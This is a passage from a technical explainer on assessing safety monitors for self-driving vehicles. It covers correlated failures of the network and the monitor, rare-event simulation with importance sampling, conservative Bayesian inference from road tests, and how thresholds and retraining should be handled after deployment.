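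The same fleet would meet about 300 hazards in that year, and would reach 59 in about ten weeks. The company therefore gets much of the best evidence about a monitor only after deployment, and only if it records every score and looks for hazards that raised no alarm.

### When the network and the monitor fail together

The formula for unhandled hazards uses the monitor's miss rate *given a hazard*, so engineers get a misleading answer if they multiply the hazard rate by a miss rate measured under other conditions.

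Suppose the example vehicle spends 1% of its time driving into low sun, but half of its hazards happen then because glare makes the network fail to detect people. Glare also affects the monitor, which misses 60% of hazards in low sun and 0.4% of the others. The engineers test the monitor with staged hazards, spread over conditions in proportion to driving time, so only 1% of them involve low sun and the measured miss rate is about 1%.

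Over a million hours the vehicle meets 100 hazards, and multiplying by 1% predicts that one will go unhandled. The actual number is about 30 (60% of 50 plus 0.4% of 50). Both measurements were accurate, but their product is too low by a factor of 30 because the network and the monitor fail in the same conditions.

Monitors that read the network's own features are a particular concern because those features may lack whatever the network overlooks. A monitor with its own sensor avoids this dependence, though fog or darkness can still affect both the monitor and the network.

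Even a monitor with its own sensor has no fixed miss rate, because the network it monitors determines which hazards it faces. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this in a driving simulator. They saved a driving network at five stages of its training and paired each version with the same monitor, a simple program that used laser distance measurements to decide when to brake. Each version first drove 2,400 scenarios with varying amounts of traffic and no monitor. Terrosi and colleagues then replayed every run that ended in a crash and let the monitor brake during the last two seconds.

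These are the results for the second and fifth versions, which were the two safest on their own:

| Traffic | Network version | Crashes per km without monitor | Share prevented by monitor | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Normal | fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice as many vehicles | second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice as many vehicles | fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

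Further training made the network itself safer, but the vehicle with both network and monitor became slightly more dangerous. Averaged over all traffic levels, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who assumed that the monitor would prevent the same share of crashes with the fifth version of the network as with the second would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth, which is 39% too low.

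Retraining can reduce the number of hazards a network causes but increase the number its monitor fails to handle. Suppose a network causes 80 easy hazards and 20 hard ones over a given distance, and the monitor handles 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. It handles 80 in total and leaves 20 unhandled. If retraining removes 60 easy hazards, the monitor handles only 23 of the remaining 40. Its success rate falls from 80% to 58%, but the vehicle is safer because 17 hazards go unhandled instead of 20. The vehicle becomes more dangerous only if retraining also creates hard hazards. If the retrained network causes 20 easy hazards and 30 hard ones, it causes half as many hazards as it originally did, but 25 go unhandled.

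The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how large it would be in a mature vehicle. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur, without claiming that it is common. Their test also excluded crashes caused by needless braking.

### Simulating rare hazards

Simulators run faster than real time and put nobody at risk, but hazards are just as rare in ordinary simulation as in driving. Estimating a probability p to within a relative error of ε takes about 1/(pε²) runs. For the example vehicle's hazards and an error of 10%, that is 360 million windows, or a million simulated hours.

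Importance sampling reduces this number. The engineer simulates dangerous conditions more often than they occur in reality, then gives each run a weight to correct for it:

estimate = (1/N) × sum of w(x) over the runs that contain an unhandled hazard, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Here N is the number of runs, x describes the conditions in a run, p(x) is the probability of those conditions in real traffic, and q(x) is their probability in the simulation.

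Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in one real window in 10,000, and the engineer makes it brake hard in half of the simulated ones. Each run with hard braking has a weight of (1/10,000)/(1/2), or 1/5,000. If 10 of 1,000 runs end in an unhandled hazard, all after hard braking, the estimated rate of unhandled hazards is 10 × (1/5,000)/1,000, or two per million windows. Ordinary simulation would need about five million runs to produce ten such events.

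The weights also affect the miss rate. Suppose the simulation produces 40 hazards in which a car cuts in, each with a weight of 1, and 10 in which a pedestrian steps out, each with a weight of 8. The monitor misses two of the car hazards and five of the pedestrian hazards. A plain count gives a miss rate of 7/50, or 14%. The weighted rate is (2 + 40)/(40 + 80), or 35%. It is higher because the monitor misses pedestrian hazards more often, and the simulation contained too few of them relative to real traffic.

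In a real traffic simulator, nobody knows in advance which conditions to make more common, so a search has to find them. The cross-entropy method does this in four steps:

1. Simulate a batch of runs, starting with ordinary traffic.
2. Pick out the most dangerous runs, for example the worst 1%.
3. Shift the probabilities of the conditions towards those in the dangerous runs, taking their weights into account.
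4. Repeat many times, then draw a final set of runs with the resulting probabilities and calculate the weighted estimate.

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used rare-event simulation to test complete driving systems on a simulated two-kilometre stretch of Californian motorway (*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*). Five other vehicles drove in ways learned from recordings of real traffic. A run counted as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a chosen limit. The search came to favour runs in which the other vehicles boxed in the tested car and those behind it drove about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as ordinary simulation did.

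The gain in precision was smaller, and it depends on whether one counts the search. For a driving network that used laser measurements, O'Kelly and colleagues estimated the probability of the rarest events in three ways:

| Method | Estimated dangerous runs per million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million ordinary runs | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 ordinary runs | 20 | 14.1 |
| 100,000 runs with importance sampling | 19.8 | 8.9 |

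Importance sampling was more precise than ordinary simulation with equal numbers of final runs, but its search had already used 500,000 runs (100 rounds of 5,000). Using all 600,000 runs for ordinary simulation would have given a standard error of about 4.6, roughly half that of importance sampling. Importance sampling did better with a camera-based network, for which the search took only 20,000 runs. With 50,000 final runs, its standard error was 18 per million, compared with 46 for ordinary simulation.

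A small standard error can be misleading. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that general-purpose searches such as the cross-entropy method can badly underestimate a rare probability while every standard check looks fine. Suppose cut-ins cause one unhandled hazard per million windows and overlooked pedestrians cause four. If the search finds the cut-ins first, it will simulate them often and may almost never simulate the overlooked pedestrians. The estimate then settles at about one per million with a tiny standard error, although the true rate is five.

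The camera-based results of O'Kelly and colleagues may hint at this. Importance sampling gave a lower probability than ordinary simulation at all four limits they tested, in one case by about 2.5 standard errors. The four estimates presumably share the same runs, so chance could also explain the pattern.

Arief and colleagues propose to estimate an upper limit on the probability instead. They train a neural network to draw a boundary around all the dangerous conditions, even if it also takes in some safe ones, and then design the importance sampling for the region inside it. If the network learns a poor boundary, the limit is too high but still valid. The guarantee that no dangerous condition lies outside the boundary requires danger to be monotonic, meaning that pushing a dangerous condition further in the same direction must leave it dangerous. This assumption may be reasonable for speed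 and distance, but it is hard to see how it could hold for everything that affects a camera image.

The number of variables is another obstacle. Liu and Feng point out that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with that number, so most such tests cover short scenes with few road users. O'Kelly and colleagues handled about 500 variables by limiting how far the search could move each one from its normal range. These limits keep the weights stable and the traffic realistic, but they also prevent the search from finding hazards outside them.

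### Errors in the simulator

The most common objection to these estimates is that p(x) comes from a model of traffic. If pedestrians step out five times as often as the model assumes, the estimated risk from them is five times too low, and more runs will not correct it. Liu and Feng argue that errors in modelling other road users are a major reason simulated performance differs from real performance. Such errors can be large, as in Leeds, where one of the simulated junctions had thousands of times too many crashes. The monitor may also score simulated images differently from real ones.

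O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their probability estimates are most useful when the traffic model is accurate. They argue that the search still finds dangerous scenarios when the model is wrong. This is a good reason to use the search to find faults, but it does not make the probability estimates more reliable.

Importance sampling also lets the engineer test some of the assumptions without new simulation runs, by recalculating the weights with a different p(x). In the hard-braking example, if cars brake hard three times as often as assumed, the estimate rises from two in a million to six in a million. Reporting the estimate over a plausible range of traffic models shows how much the conclusion depends on them. However, reweighting cannot correct for unrealistic images or for events that the simulator cannot produce.

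Reconstructing real crashes avoids some guesswork about traffic. Waymo simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because these crashes come from human driving, they contain few of the hazards that an automated vehicle might create, such as stopping on a motorway because of a false alarm.

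### Combining road tests with prior evidence

Unlike the rule of three, Bayesian methods use what the engineers knew before the test. The engineers state how probable each failure rate seemed beforehand, and the test results update those probabilities. When the test contains no failures, the updated probabilities depend heavily on the starting ones, and nobody can justify a complete set of starting probabilities for failure rates this low.

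*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a more cautious version called conservative Bayesian inference. The engineer states only a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the vehicle has reached a certain goal. The method then uses the set of starting probabilities that gives the lowest confidence in safety while still fitting those beliefs.

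For a test without failures, the worst case has only two possibilities: the vehicle exactly meets its goal, or its failure rate is just above the limit that the engineer wants to prove. For rare events, the confidence after T clean hours is therefore

θe^(−gT) / [θe^(−gT) + (1 − θ)e^(−rT)],

where θ is the prior confidence in the goal, g is the goal and r is the limit.

Suppose the goal for the example vehicle is one unhandled hazard per 10 million hours and the limit is still one per 100,000. The clean hours needed for 95% confidence are:

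| Prior confidence in the goal | Hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519,000 |
| 50% | 297,000 |
| 90% | 75,000 |

The rule of three gives nearly the same answer as a prior confidence of 50%. Zhao and colleagues found a similar range for road deaths, with a goal 100 times better than human drivers. The required distance was 69 million miles at a prior confidence of 90% and 476 million at 10%, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

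A single failure can reverse the advantage. Suppose the engineer also assumes that no vehicle can do better than one unhandled hazard per billion hours. If one such hazard occurs during the test, the 90% case needs about a million hours in total, compared with 474,000 for the ordinary calculation. In the worst case, a good vehicle is now almost perfect, so the failure is strong evidence that the vehicle is a bad one. When Zhao and colleagues allowed for 43 deaths and a limit 20% below the human rate, their method required 79 billion miles, about 16 times Kalra and Paddock's figure. Zhao and colleagues defend the difference as necessary to avoid hidden optimism.

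The saving depends on whether anyone can justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest justifying it with simulation, the record of similar systems, or checks on a safety subsystem simple enough to verify. A rule that compares braking distance with laser measurements might qualify. A novelty score is a much weaker candidate, because nobody can prove that hazards will produce high scores. The method never supports a claim stronger than the stated goal, however long the clean record, so engineers can't use testing to turn a modest belief into an extreme one.

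Using records of past operation as evidence is an established practice. Zhao and colleagues note that IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, and EN 50129, a standard for railway signalling, both include "proven in use" arguments. When a vehicle's software changes often, it is hard to decide which past operation counts as evidence.

Waymo handles this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for public roads. It evaluates each release against set criteria before approving it, then uses crash statistics to check whether the process is working. This approach does not require driving millions of miles with every release, but much of the evidence for safety must then come from simulations and other tests, which have the weaknesses described above.

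### Changing the threshold after deployment

The least disruptive update changes only the threshold. If the company has recorded every score, it can calculate when the new threshold would have triggered an alarm in past driving. Lowering a simple threshold keeps every past alarm, so the recorded miss rate can only stay the same or fall. The number of false alarms rises, and the company can calculate the increase from the same records.

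Recorded drives don't show what happens after an added alarm, because the vehicle will now brake where it used to drive on. Lowering the threshold therefore requires new driving to test the interventions, even when the effect on alarms is known exactly. Raising the threshold avoids some needless stops but can make the monitor miss hazards it used to catch, so the company has to recheck every recorded hazard.

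After a missed hazard, a company will be under pressure to lower the threshold until the monitor would have caught it. If it does this every time, the threshold ends up just below the lowest hazardous score on record. This rule still has the ranking guarantee described earlier, as long as hazards are independent and come from the same source. But the lowest score on record can only fall as hazards accumulate, so false alarms keep increasing. For monitor A, the typical false-alarm rate rises from 24 an hour with ten recorded hazards to about 83 with 59. Eventually the company has to accept a known miss or find a better score.

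Changing the network is a much larger update. The company can run the new network on old recordings to get new scores and reset the threshold, but those recordings contain only the hazards the old network got into. Terrosi and colleagues therefore conclude that engineers have to test the network and monitor together after every network change.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old test record carries over. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers, given the earlier prior confidence of 90%. The company then releases version B:

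| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further clean miles needed on B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

Version B needs more testing than version A did if the only stated belief about B is 80% confidence that it is no worse than A. A's test relied on a strong belief that A had met its goal, and there is no such belief about B. The worst case includes a 20% chance that A is nearly perfect and B is just over the limit, and no amount of driving with A can rule that out. The same calculation applies to moving an unchanged vehicle to a new city.

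Frequent updates also give a bad release more chances to pass. If ten successive releases were all just over the limit, and each were tested at 95% confidence, there would be a 40% chance that at least one passed. To keep that chance below 5%, each test would need 99.5% confidence. For the example vehicle, this raises the clean driving required for each release from 300,000 hours to about 530,000.
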